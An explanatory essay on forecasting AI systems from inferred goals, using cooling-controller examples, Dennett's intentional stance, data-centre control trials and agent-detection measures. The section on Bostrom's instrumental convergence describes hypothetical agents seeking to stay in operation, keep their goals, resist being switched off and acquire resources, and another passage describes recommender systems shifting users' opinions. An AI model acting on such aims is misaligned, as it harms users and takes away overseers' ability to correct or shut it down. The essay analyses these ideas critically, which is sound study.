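# Predicting what an AI system will do by inferring its goals from its behaviour

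## What it means to predict a system from its goals

Predicting a system from its goals means using what its actions are aimed at to forecast what it will do, without tracing the machinery that produces those actions. People routinely predict one another this way, and they do the same with machines, including AI systems whose inner workings are too large for anyone to follow in detail.

The controller that runs an office building's cooling reads the indoor temperature and, once an hour, picks one of three settings: off, low or high. An office worker has never seen its code, but she knows that it keeps the building cool and saves energy. On an afternoon when it is 35 °C outside, she can predict that the cooling will run, that it will ease off in the evening, and that it will work harder if someone props the doors open. These predictions would hold even if every component in the plant room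 were replaced. But she can't predict whether the controller will pick low or high at three o'clock, because she doesn't know how much comfort it gives up to save a unit of energy.

### Three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard description of this kind of prediction in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He asked how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer and distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

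An observer taking the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the controller, that state includes the voltage at the temperature sensor, the state of each transistor and the pressure of the refrigerant. The method always works in principle, but a computer has too many variables for it to be practical, so people keep it for breakdowns, where one obvious physical fact is enough to predict the result. For example, if flood water gets into the control cabinet, the cooling will stop. Dennett held that only this stance can predict a malfunction.

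Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and predicts what a system will do from what each part is for. A technician who has the controller's program can follow its instructions from the sensor reading to the setting, assuming that every part works. The forecast fails if a part breaks down. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Anyone can tell from its face when it will ring, but not if it has been filled with liquid helium. A system can also be too complex to predict this way. Dennett thought in 1971 that the best chess programs already were, even for their own designers.

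The remaining stance, and the one the office worker took, is the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. "Rational" here means only choosing the best action relative to some goals, constraints and information. So the observer has to know the controller's aims and their relative weights, the constraints (three settings, one choice an hour) and the sensor readings.

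Such a prediction can fail in several ways. The observer may be wrong about what information the controller has. For example, if a sensor in direct sunlight reads too high, the controller will cool a building that is already cool. Two actions may serve the goal equally well. The controller may be better than the observer at finding the best action, and start cooling at dawn for reasons she hasn't thought of. Or the controller may be poorly designed and miss the best action, which she can't foresee if she assumes the design is good.

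An observer can change stance at will. Dennett's example is a person who takes the intentional stance when playing chess against a computer, the design stance when redesigning its program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. He advised using the intentional stance when the other two are impractical and there is reason to think the system is well designed.

The intentional stance mostly predicts what a system won't do. Dennett estimates that in a typical chess position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, and in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says the stance can usually eliminate ninety per cent of the legal moves. It won't predict a stock trader's exact orders, but it may let us be very confident that he won't buy utilities today. On the hot afternoon it eliminates "off", which is all that someone worried about the server room overheating needs to know.

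### Where the beliefs and desires come from

An observer could make up beliefs and desires to suit any behaviour, so the method needs rules for attributing them. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. For the controller, these include the present temperature and what each setting did yesterday, but not the colour of the carpet. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as the sunlit sensor, and that explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. The rule for desires is to attribute those the system ought to have. For people, these include survival, food and comfort, and then whatever they believe to be the best means to them. The observer first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, then revises that assumption downward in light of the evidence.

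Predicting what a system will do requires knowing both its beliefs and its goals. Dennett imagines a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. To predict which way it will run, an observer needs to know both what the mouse has seen and what it wants. Dennett grants that this is circular, since attributing beliefs depends on attributing goals and vice versa. He grounds both in the creature's needs, the regularities of its behaviour and the assumption that it is well designed.

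He also says that when such a forecast fails, people first suppose that the other person hadn't heard or seen something, or cared about something more than they had thought. Only later do they doubt that the person is rational. This is sensible with colleagues, but an observer who keeps making such adjustments can defend almost any attribution. If the controller picks high on a day when she expected low, she can say that it gives comfort more weight than she thought, or that it overestimated how hot the rooms were. Both explanations fit today's choice, but they give different forecasts for tomorrow.

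### Goals, utility functions, policies and world models

To tell such repairs apart, an observer needs stricter terms than belief and desire. A *goal* is what a system's actions are directed at, described so that it says what the system would do if circumstances changed. "Keep the building cool and save energy" is a goal in loose form. A *utility function* makes it exact: it is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. Let the controller's utility be

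utility = −(degrees above 22 °C) − *w* × (energy used, in kWh)

where *w* is the *trade-off weight*, the number of degrees of discomfort the controller accepts to save one kilowatt-hour. At three o'clock on the hot afternoon, with *w* = 0.5, the choice looks like this:

| Setting | Indoor temperature an hour later | Energy used | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 28 °C | 0 kWh | −6 |
| Low | 24 °C | 4 kWh | −4 |
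| High | 22 °C | 10 kWh | −5 |

Low has the highest utility. With *w* = 0.2, the utilities of low and high become −2.8 and −2, so high has the highest utility instead. This is why the office worker could rule out "off" but could not predict whether the system would choose low or high.

A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. For example, the controller's policy might be to choose low when it is 35 °C outside at three in the afternoon. A *world model* is the set of beliefs about cause and effect that a system acts on, or acts as if it had. The controller's world model supplies the temperatures and energy figures in the table. An error in the world model can change the action without changing the goal. If the model wrongly predicted that low would leave the rooms at 27 °C, low would score −7, and high would score best under the same utility function.

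None of this requires a line of code with a utility function in it. The controller may only behave as if it had one.

### The goal it was built for and the goal it pursues

A system's *design objective* is what people built or trained it to do well, which may differ from the goal it pursues. Suppose the building's owner tuned the controller over one summer to keep the staff comfortable and the bills low. The resulting controller may instead have the goal of holding down the reading of one wall sensor. Over the summer, both goals lead to the same behaviour. In the autumn, someone puts a coffee machine under the sensor. Its heat raises the reading, and the controller cools a floor of people who are already cold. An observer who assumed that the controller's goal was its design objective would have predicted that it would not cool the floor.

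This looks the same from outside as the case of the sunlit sensor, where the goal was right but the information was false. A second, accurate thermometer would help to distinguish the two cases. A controller directed at the comfort of the staff, and able to use the new reading, would change its behaviour, while one directed at the wall sensor would carry on as before.

Predicting a system's behaviour from a known goal differs from predicting it from an inferred one. If an engineer wrote the utility function and the program computes with it, the observer has the right goal, though the forecast can still fail because the program has a bad world model or chooses its actions poorly. If the observer has only inferred the goal from the system's actions, the goal itself may also be wrong. Observers of systems that are trained rather than programmed are usually in this second position, because the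 design objective is written down but the system's goal is not.

Dennett's rule about the desires a system *ought* to have is weakest here, because it depends on what designers or natural selection made the system for. Another philosopher, Bennett (1993), objected to that dependence in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. People attributed thoughts and wants for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution, and in his view an animal's behaviour across actual and possible environments is what justifies doing so. The coffee machine example supports Bennett. The owner's intention is a good first guess at the controller's goal, but the controller's behaviour can show that the guess is wrong.

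### A claim about new circumstances

The "would behave" in Bennett's formula matters because two systems that behave identically now can behave differently when circumstances change. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* with two players of noughts and crosses. One uses the minimax algorithm, which takes the rules, works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other uses a lookup table that lists a move for every position. The two play identically under the normal rules. If someone reverses the rules so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays optimally, but the table player makes its old moves and loses to any half-competent opponent.

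Nobody could have distinguished the two from a record of ordinary games. Shah concludes that calling a system goal-directed means claiming that an observer can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve the goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) also want to use inferred goals and beliefs to predict behaviour in new situations, including those where nobody can carry out a comprehensive safety evaluation.

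The controller could also have a lookup-table twin, a copy that stores last summer's settings by hour and outdoor temperature and repeats them. Suppose the owner then installs a chiller that needs half the energy, so that the low setting uses 2 kWh and the high setting uses 5. With *w* = 0.5, low now scores −3 and high scores −2.5 for the original controller. It switches to high once its world model includes the new consumption, while the copy stays on low.

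The table player could be said to have a goal, which is to follow its table. Shah wants to exclude such goals but admits that he doesn't know how to do it in theory. The intuition for excluding them is sound enough, because this "goal" is the same as the policy, and stating it means writing out every entry in the table.

His other caution, which is harder to set aside, is that people sometimes describe a system by its goal because the description is accurate, and sometimes because they know too little to do better. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned a video game by playing against itself. Anyone who knows how it trained can guess that it never encountered certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. Knowing only that it is trying to win doesn't support this prediction, so in this case some knowledge of the design is more useful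 for prediction than knowledge of the goal.

### What makes the attribution correct

If a goal predicts the controller well, in new circumstances as well as old ones, then for Dennett there is nothing further to find out about whether the controller really has that goal. In his view, having beliefs and desires is just being a system about which the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions, and holding a particular belief is just having that belief appear in the most predictive interpretation of the system.

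Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance would apply even to a lectern. If we say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He answers that the attribution adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit. But this seems to make goals depend on the observer's ignorance, since an engineer who fully understands a thermostat doesn't need its "desires" to predict it either. Dennett replies that we are free to choose the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. Martians who could compute Wall Street particle by particle would still be missing something if they didn't see that countless different finger movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares.

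Dennett later made the idea of an objective pattern precise. A picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. If a description such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes fewer bits, the pattern is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A summer's log from the controller holds about 2,200 hourly settings. If one utility function, the weather record and a short list of exceptions reproduce those settings, the goal is a real pattern in that sense.

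Realists think that having a belief takes more than showing a pattern in behaviour. On the representationalist view, to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right causal part in reasoning and action. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in a language of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) counts most contemporary philosophers of mind as broadly holding this view. Applied to goals, the view requires something inside the controller that stands for 22 °C and steers its choices. Dennett thinks human brains will probably turn out to contain some version of these representations, but he insists that this is a separate empirical claim and that doubting it is no reason to doubt the pattern in behaviour.

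*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether such attributions are justified for AI systems, and argues that, on Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that it has agency. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers language models and notes that, on the intentional-stance view, an explicit inner representation would perhaps be enough for belief but isn't necessary, because states such as belief ultimately depend on what the system would do in counterfactual situations.

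The realist's one strong practical point about forecasting is that a person who inspects the two noughts-and-crosses programs can see how they differ before anyone changes the rules. Dennett can accept this and say that inspection is useful because it shows what each program would do. The two sides still disagree about a system that behaves in every possible circumstance as if it had a goal but has nothing inside that corresponds to that goal, though no forecast depends on how that case is settled.

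Whichever side is right, the observer has the same questions to answer, in this order:

1. If the goal and the world model are known, what will the system do, and how reliably?
2. Does any goal describe this system better than a list of its habits would?
3. Which goal would have made the observed actions likely?
4. Which other goals fit those actions just as well?
5. In a situation where nobody has watched the system, which actions do all of these goals exclude?
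6. When that situation arrives, does the system do what the observer forecast?

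## Forecasting actions when the goal is known

An observer who knows a system's goal and its world model can forecast its next action. She lists the actions available to the system, works out what outcome its world model predicts for each, scores those outcomes with its utility function, and forecasts the action with the highest score. She has to use the world model's predictions even where she knows they are wrong, because the system acts on them.

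### Three plans for a hot day

Suppose the building's cooling controller now plans a whole day at a time and has three plans to choose from. Plan A cools the rooms early, before the heat arrives. It uses 40 kWh, and the rooms never get too warm. Plan B cools steadily all day, uses 50 kWh and leaves the rooms too warm by 1 degree-hour, which means one degree over the limit for one hour. Plan C lets the temperature drift upwards, which takes only 20 kWh but costs 6 degree-hours. The controller picks the plan with the lowest cost, where

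cost = energy used (kWh) + *w* × degree-hours too warm

The trade-off weight *w* now multiplies the discomfort instead of the energy. It is the number of kilowatt-hours the controller will use to avoid one degree-hour, so the weight of 0.5 degrees per kilowatt-hour in the hourly example becomes *w* = 2, and 0.2 becomes *w* = 5.

| Plan | Cost | Cost at *w* = 2 | Cost at *w* = 5 | Cost at *w* = 5 if the controller expects C to cost 2 degree-hours |
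|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cool early | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B: cool steadily | 50 + *w* | 52 | 55 | 55 |
| C: let it drift | 20 + 6*w* | 32 | 50 | 30 |

Plan B is worse than plan A for every weight *w* of zero or more, because it uses 10 kWh more and leaves the rooms warmer, so an observer can rule it out without knowing *w*. The choice between A and C depends on the weight. A is better when 40 is smaller than 20 + 6*w*, which happens when *w* is above 10/3, and C is better below that. An observer who knows only that *w* lies between 4 and 8 can forecast A with confidence. If she knows only that it lies between 2 and 5, both A and C remain possible, and she will have to use the controller's past choices to narrow down the weight.

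Now suppose that *w* is 5 and the observer knows it. Plan A costs 40 and plan C costs 50, so she forecasts A. But the controller's world model dates from when the building had thick blinds, which the tenants have since taken down, and it predicts that drifting will cost only 2 degree-hours. On that prediction C costs 30. The controller lets the temperature drift, the rooms overheat by the full 6 degree-hours, and her forecast is wrong even though she had the goal and the weight exactly right. With that world model, the controller would pick A only if *w* were above 10. (Bellot and colleagues have worked out formal limits on what an observer can forecast when she doesn't know a system's beliefs.)

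Her forecast can also be wrong if she overlooks an option. Suppose the controller can also open the roof vents overnight, for 10 kWh and 2 degree-hours. At *w* = 5, that plan has a weighted total of 20, the lowest of the four. So to forecast what a system will do, she needs to know its options, beliefs and trade-off weight as well as its goal.

### Cooling systems that choose this way

Some real cooling systems choose their settings in much the same way, and the published trials give some idea of how well such forecasts would do. Google's system is the best known, and in 2016 it only recommended settings to the people running the company's data centres. Google (2016) reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that this claim was later criticised for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

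By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, say its objective was to use as little energy as possible within a set of safety constraints. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The system discarded actions it had low confidence in and sent the best of the rest to the data centre, where a local control system checked the choice against its own constraints. Over nine months, the improvement on past energy efficiency grew from 12 per cent to around 30 per cent.

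Some of the system's actions surprised its operators. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed that it used winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. In hindsight, this follows from the objective. The operators knew what the system was for, but unlike its networks, they hadn't calculated how much energy the colder water would save.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as a confirmed case, because the system may have used predictive control, where a program simulates the result of each action and picks the best one. The label makes little difference to an observer, because the program, as Gamble and Gao describe it, compared predicted outcomes and chose among them.

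*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related controller in far more detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tried it on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It chose combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Every five minutes it generated about 100,000 combinations that obeyed 59 constraints on the settings. Ten neural networks then predicted how much energy each combination would use and whether it would push any of 24 measured quantities past its limit. The controller discarded combinations predicted to exceed a limit and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks.

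The system chose the top-scoring combination only 95 per cent of the time. Otherwise it drew at random from the remaining combinations to gather new data. A parameter, which is a form of *choice precision*, set how strongly the draw favoured high scores. When choice precision is near zero, every option is about equally likely, and when it is very high, the top-scoring option is nearly always chosen. Even an observer with perfect copies of the networks could not have forecast the random draws exactly. To predict how many chillers would run, she would also have needed the hand-written rules that set the number, because the engineers had kept that decision out of the search.

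The team alternated days between the new controller and Trane's rule-based one for three months at each site, and compared hours with similar weather and cooling load. The new controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It saved energy partly by making the water that carries heat away from the chillers colder than the old rules did. This took more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers.

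The controller also set a chiller to 47 °F, although the water supplied to the building was supposed to stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C). This would have looked like a violation, but the chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the master sensor used to measure compliance, so a setting of 47 °F produced water that the master sensor recorded as 45 °F. The networks had learned about this error from the data. An observer who knew the goal and the limit, but not the error, would have confidently but wrongly ruled out a setting of 47 °F.

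The engineers also had trouble forecasting the controller's behaviour, although they had helped to write its constraints. Luo and colleagues admit that its behaviour "didn't match our expectations", because the constraints interacted in complex ways. Sometimes no combination of settings satisfied all of them, and control of the plant had to revert to the old rules. At other times the constraints excluded settings that the old rules used. Each constraint had seemed reasonable when the team wrote it, but nobody had worked out which combinations of settings would satisfy them all.

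The team had a good way to check the controller's beliefs. Early versions of the networks ignored the settings and predicted energy use from the other readings alone, because the old rules had rarely varied the settings, so the data showed little about their effects. If a world model predicts the same energy use for every option, an observer who knows that the goal is to save energy still can't predict which option the controller will choose. So the engineers built tests in which they took a moment when two chillers were running, changed the number to one in the input, and compared the predicted change in energy use with what experts and past data led them to expect. They relied on these tests when deciding whether to deploy a new version. Anyone with access to the networks could use the same method to forecast the controller's actions without assuming that its beliefs were true.

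### How far ahead, and for whom

The goal "use as little energy as possible" is incomplete unless it specifies the period over which the system counts energy. The networks in Luo and colleagues' controller predicted only the next 15 minutes. The benefit of plan A in the three-option example comes hours after the cooling has run, so a controller that looked 15 minutes ahead would count the energy used to cool early but miss the benefit. An observer who assumed that the controller was saving energy over the whole day might wrongly forecast plan A.

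A controller that plans further ahead does behave as its goal suggests. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated one that heated part of a building through five cold days in Indiana. Its objective was to minimise the cost of electricity over the whole period while keeping the temperature within 1 °C of normal when people were at home and awake, and within 2 °C otherwise. In the simulation, the controller kept the rooms as cold as the limits allowed and heated them before large price rises, as an observer could have forecast from this objective.

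The same simulation shows why the observer needs to know the exact objective. The controller ran only one of two zones, and its objective covered only that zone's bill, which fell by $1.83, or 18 per cent. But the controlled zone was colder and drew heat through the wall from its neighbour, whose heating bill rose by $1.21. The whole building saved only 62 cents out of $40.66, about 1.5 per cent. Someone who thought the goal was to save the building money would have expected a much larger saving.

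This problem also affects reported savings from real buildings. Khabbazi and Kircher note that of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, 46 described tests of a controller in only part of the building, and none of those explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from the rest. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found that only about 4 per cent of papers on these two methods report field trials.

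In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller for 2,000 hours in a working data centre and saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling energy without breaking a safety or operating constraint. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* reports that predictive control in a large office building between 2020 and 2025 saved 45 per cent of the energy when set to maximise efficiency. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such figures aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save. The figures also measure how well a controller met its objective, not how well anybody could have forecast its settings, and the surprises suggest that forecasting the settings would have been harder.

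### Forecasting the result without the actions

A cooling controller has a dozen settings, but a general agent, such as a program that can write code, send messages and spend money, has more possible actions than anyone can list. The observer therefore can't carry out the four steps for such an agent. It may also know things that she doesn't, in which case she can't say what it expects from each action.

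Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that an observer who can't predict an agent's actions may still be able to forecast the result. He imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. A novice who tries to guess the next move can only choose whatever looks best to her, so in any given position she would guess the same move for either player, even though she believes Kasparov is stronger. But that belief does lead her to expect that the final position will be a win for Kasparov, and a draw or a loss would count against her forecast. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city, where the passenger can predict where the car will end up without being able to predict any of the turns.

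A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion thread about Yudkowsky's essay, objects that coins also produce predictable results from unpredictable steps. About half of a large number of fair tosses will come up heads, even though nobody can predict a single toss and coins don't have goals. The commenter is right that this kind of predictability doesn't prove there is a goal, but the driver and the coin respond differently to interference. If a road is closed, the driver takes another route and still reaches the airport. If someone weights the coin, the proportion of heads changes and nothing brings it back to half. The forecasts also have different sources. The proportion of heads can be calculated from the chances of each toss, whereas the novice doesn't know the chances of each of Kasparov's moves and bases her forecast on knowing that he is trying to win.

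Yudkowsky's argument applies only when the observer knows what the agent is aiming at and whether it is capable enough to get there. In chess the observer knows both, because the rules define winning and Kasparov's record shows his strength. Google's cooling system fits the argument fairly well. An observer who knew its objective and trusted its engineers could have forecast that energy use would fall, even though the cold water would have surprised her. But capability depends on the situation. Luo and colleagues found that their controller saved less energy on hot days with a heavy load. They suggest that the equipment was then running near maximum capacity, which left the controller less room to make clever choices. A forecast of the same saving all year round would therefore have been too high for the summer.

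Forecasting success has a more serious limitation when the observer is worried about side effects, because it doesn't tell her how the agent will reach its goal. The route hardly matters in a chess game, because the rules permit only legal moves and the players care about the result. But the passenger in the car can forecast that she will arrive without knowing whether the driver will run a red light on the way. In Khabbazi and Kircher's simulation, an observer could correctly forecast that the controlled zone's bill would fall without knowing what would happen to the bill next door. An agent with many options has many ways to reach its goal, and the more capable it is, the more of those ways the observer won't have thought of.

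### Aims that serve almost any goal

Yudkowsky's forecast requires a known goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for forecasts that work without one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) considers how to predict a *superintelligent* agent, one that reasons far better than any human. If its designers succeed in giving it a particular goal, observers can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they copy it from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. If nobody knows its goal, observers can still ask what would be useful for almost any goal. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such aims and notes exceptions.

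| Intermediate aim | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | An agent that still exists later can go on working towards its goal | Copies of the agent could do the work instead |
| Keeping its present goals | With different goals, it would stop working towards these | Changing a goal might win the trust of others |
| Better reasoning and information | It makes better decisions | Reliable advice is available, or improvement costs too much |
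| Better technology | It gets more of what it values from the same inputs | Development costs more than it brings in |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal | Resources cost too much to acquire, or rivals already hold them |

Suppose that the controller in the three-option example can also run a cleaning cycle at dawn, which uses 1 kWh and cuts the energy needed for the rest of the day by 10 per cent. The total to be minimised then falls from 40 to 37 for plan A, from 50 + *w* to 46 + *w* for plan B, and from 20 + 6*w* to 19 + 6*w* for plan C. Because cleaning lowers the total under every plan and for every *w*, an observer who doesn't know *w* can forecast that the controller will clean, although she still can't say whether it will cool early or let the temperature drift.

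Bostrom thinks observers can predict these aims but not the specific actions, because an agent may find ways of pursuing them that don't occur to anyone else. Observers might predict that an agent will try to acquire resources, for example, without knowing whether it will earn money, borrow it or steal it.

Critics object that the argument applies only to agents that pursue large-scale goals consistently. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes gains nothing from resources it could use next year. An agent that follows fixed rules about what it may do, whatever the consequences, might leave useful resources alone. An agent that pursues conflicting goals on different days has little reason to protect any of them. The fact that humans seek money and influence is weak evidence about machines, because evolution may have given people those drives directly.

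Luo and colleagues' controller supports the objection, as far as one narrow system can. An operator could switch it off at any time and return the plant to the old rules, which used more energy, so staying in charge would have served its objective. But it had no incentive to try to stay in charge, because none of its 12 settings controlled the switch and its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A careless reading of Bostrom would wrongly predict that it would try. Similarly, a controller that counted energy only over the next 15 minutes would skip the cleaning cycle, because the savings come later.

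None of this refutes Bostrom, whose thesis concerns agents intelligent enough to recognise such reasons and able to act on them. He also argues that small goals are not necessarily safe. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. Each check helps less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking as long as it loses nothing by doing so and no other action has a higher expected utility.

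This reply assumes an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, however small the gain. An agent that only needs to be confident enough, or for which each check takes more effort than it is worth, has no reason to keep checking. So the disagreement is largely about what kind of agents people will build. Companies have a commercial incentive to build agents that can manage long projects with little supervision, and those would meet Bostrom's conditions better than a cooling controller does. But an agent can be very good at answering difficult questions without carrying any aim over from one question to the next. To forecast that a particular system will resist being switched off, an observer would need evidence that it plans far enough ahead for this to matter, that it has some means of resisting, and that it pursues the same goal across different situations. The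 system's intelligence alone doesn't establish the last of these.

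## Checking whether a goal describes the system at all

Predicting a system's behaviour from a goal works only if the system behaves as though it had that goal. An observer who has only watched the system needs to check this, and a run of successful predictions isn't enough to confirm it.

Shah raises this objection to the intentional stance. Even if a goal has correctly predicted everything an AI system has done so far, those predictions all concern situations that people have already seen, none of which ended in catastrophe. People fear that an advanced AI system will do something new and disastrous because it is pursuing the wrong goal, and the goal's past success doesn't explain why it should keep predicting the system's behaviour in new situations. Shah thinks the explanation has to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside, what kinds of behaviour its training tends to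 produce, or trends across many systems.

One reply is that an observer can test the goal by changing the circumstances, forecasting what a system with that goal would do, and rejecting the goal if the forecast fails. A goal that has survived several such tests deserves more trust than one that has only fitted behaviour already recorded. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because some situations are too dangerous or too remote to stage. For those, the observer still needs a reason to think that what made the goal predictive in the tests will also be present. But the tests can at least eliminate goals that fitted by coincidence.

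### Changing what the actions do

Suppose last summer was so regular that a timer with no thermometer would have run the building's cooling on exactly the same schedule as the controller. The two logs would be identical, so a goal that summarised one neatly would summarise the other just as neatly. Dennett's standard for a real pattern therefore can't distinguish the timer from the controller if the observer applies it only to the log.

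In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. One way to test this is to partly block a duct, so that the low setting leaves the rooms at 27 °C instead of 24 °C for the same 4 kWh. In the hourly example with *w* = 0.5, low then scores −7 and high scores −5, so high becomes the best choice. The controller switches to high once it has learned about the blockage, while the timer stays on low.

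"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice. The mouse stands between two squares and chooses to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time by choosing right and 30 per cent by choosing left. If the experimenter makes the ice slippery enough that the mouse slips three times in four, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that wants the cheese will start going left once it has had enough trials to notice the change. By contrast, a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is very good at stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

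The full procedure also identifies what the system is after:

1. List the variables that might matter. For the controller, these could be the setting, the room temperature, the energy used and the electricity bill.
2. Change how one variable depends on its causes, hold the other relationships fixed, and let the system learn about the change.
3. See whether the system's policy changes.
4. Repeat the experiment after cutting the variable off from its own consequences. If the policy still responds, the system values that variable for its own sake. If it stops responding, the variable was only a means to something else.
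5. Repeat it after cutting the system's action off from its effects. If the policy still responds, the system wasn't responding for the sake of a result.

Step 4 could show whether the controller is saving energy or saving money. The owner switches to a flat monthly fee, so energy use no longer affects the bill, and then fits a part that halves the high setting's consumption to 5 kWh. If the controller's goal includes saving energy, the new part will make it switch from low, which scores −4, to high, which now scores −2.5. If its goal includes only comfort and the bill, it will already have switched to high when the flat fee began, and the new part will not change its behaviour.

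Step 5 identifies a different kind of system that only appears to have a goal. A timer whose clock runs fast in the heat might change its settings after someone blocks the duct, because the rooms get warmer. But it would make the same changes if its output wire were disconnected and someone else were running the plant.

Kenton and colleagues use the adaptation test to correct a claim about recommendation systems. A system rewarded for clicks may push people towards extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. Some researchers had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead, and concluded that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, a change in how recommendations shift people's opinions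 will change the predicted clicks, which will in turn change the system's policy. By the test, such a system influences opinions in a goal-directed way.

A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most policies learned by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting when training ends.

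The cooling controller passes only because it keeps its world model up to date. If its engineers had frozen that model at the end of last summer, it would stay on low after the blockage, just as the timer does. An observer should therefore use last summer's model to predict what a frozen controller will do tomorrow, and use its goal and the blocked duct to predict what it will do after its next retraining. A language model falls in between. Its weights don't change after training, but its instructions can describe a change, so a tester can see whether it adapts within one conversation.

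Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Agents must always choose the best option and break ties the same way every time, so the controller that Luo and colleagues tested, which sometimes chose at random, wouldn't qualify. The experimenter must also be able to alter any relationship and make sure the agent can respond. Real experiments can still use the basic idea, but the proof no longer guarantees that the results are correct.

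### Scoring a goal against chance

The adaptation test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, closer to Dennett's view that a goal is worth attributing as far as it helps with prediction. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is the amount by which a utility function predicts a system's actions better than blind guessing does. They illustrate it with a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation, with natural logarithms, goes like this:

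1. Choose the utility function to test. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out how a mouse with that utility function would behave at each level of choice precision, written β. It takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility).
3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. This is log 2, or about 0.69, at which the model mouse also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
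4. Average the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's actual choices: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the same average for blind guessing, which is log 0.5 = −0.69.

The score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the most that a choice between two options allows, and one that wandered at random would score 0. In general,

score = max over β of the average of Σ [log P_β(action) − log(1 / number of options)]

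where the sum runs over the system's decisions and the average is over how the system actually behaves. The exponential rule in step 2 comes from taking, for each level of success, the most random policy that achieves it. The model then assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does, an idea borrowed from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

The controller has three settings, so it can score at most log 3, or 1.10, for each decision. If it picks low at three o'clock on every hot afternoon, it scores 1.10 for that decision under the utility function with *w* = 0.5. With *w* = 0.2, under which high is the best choice, it scores only 0.12. An observer can therefore use the measure to see that one trade-off weight describes the controller and another hardly does.

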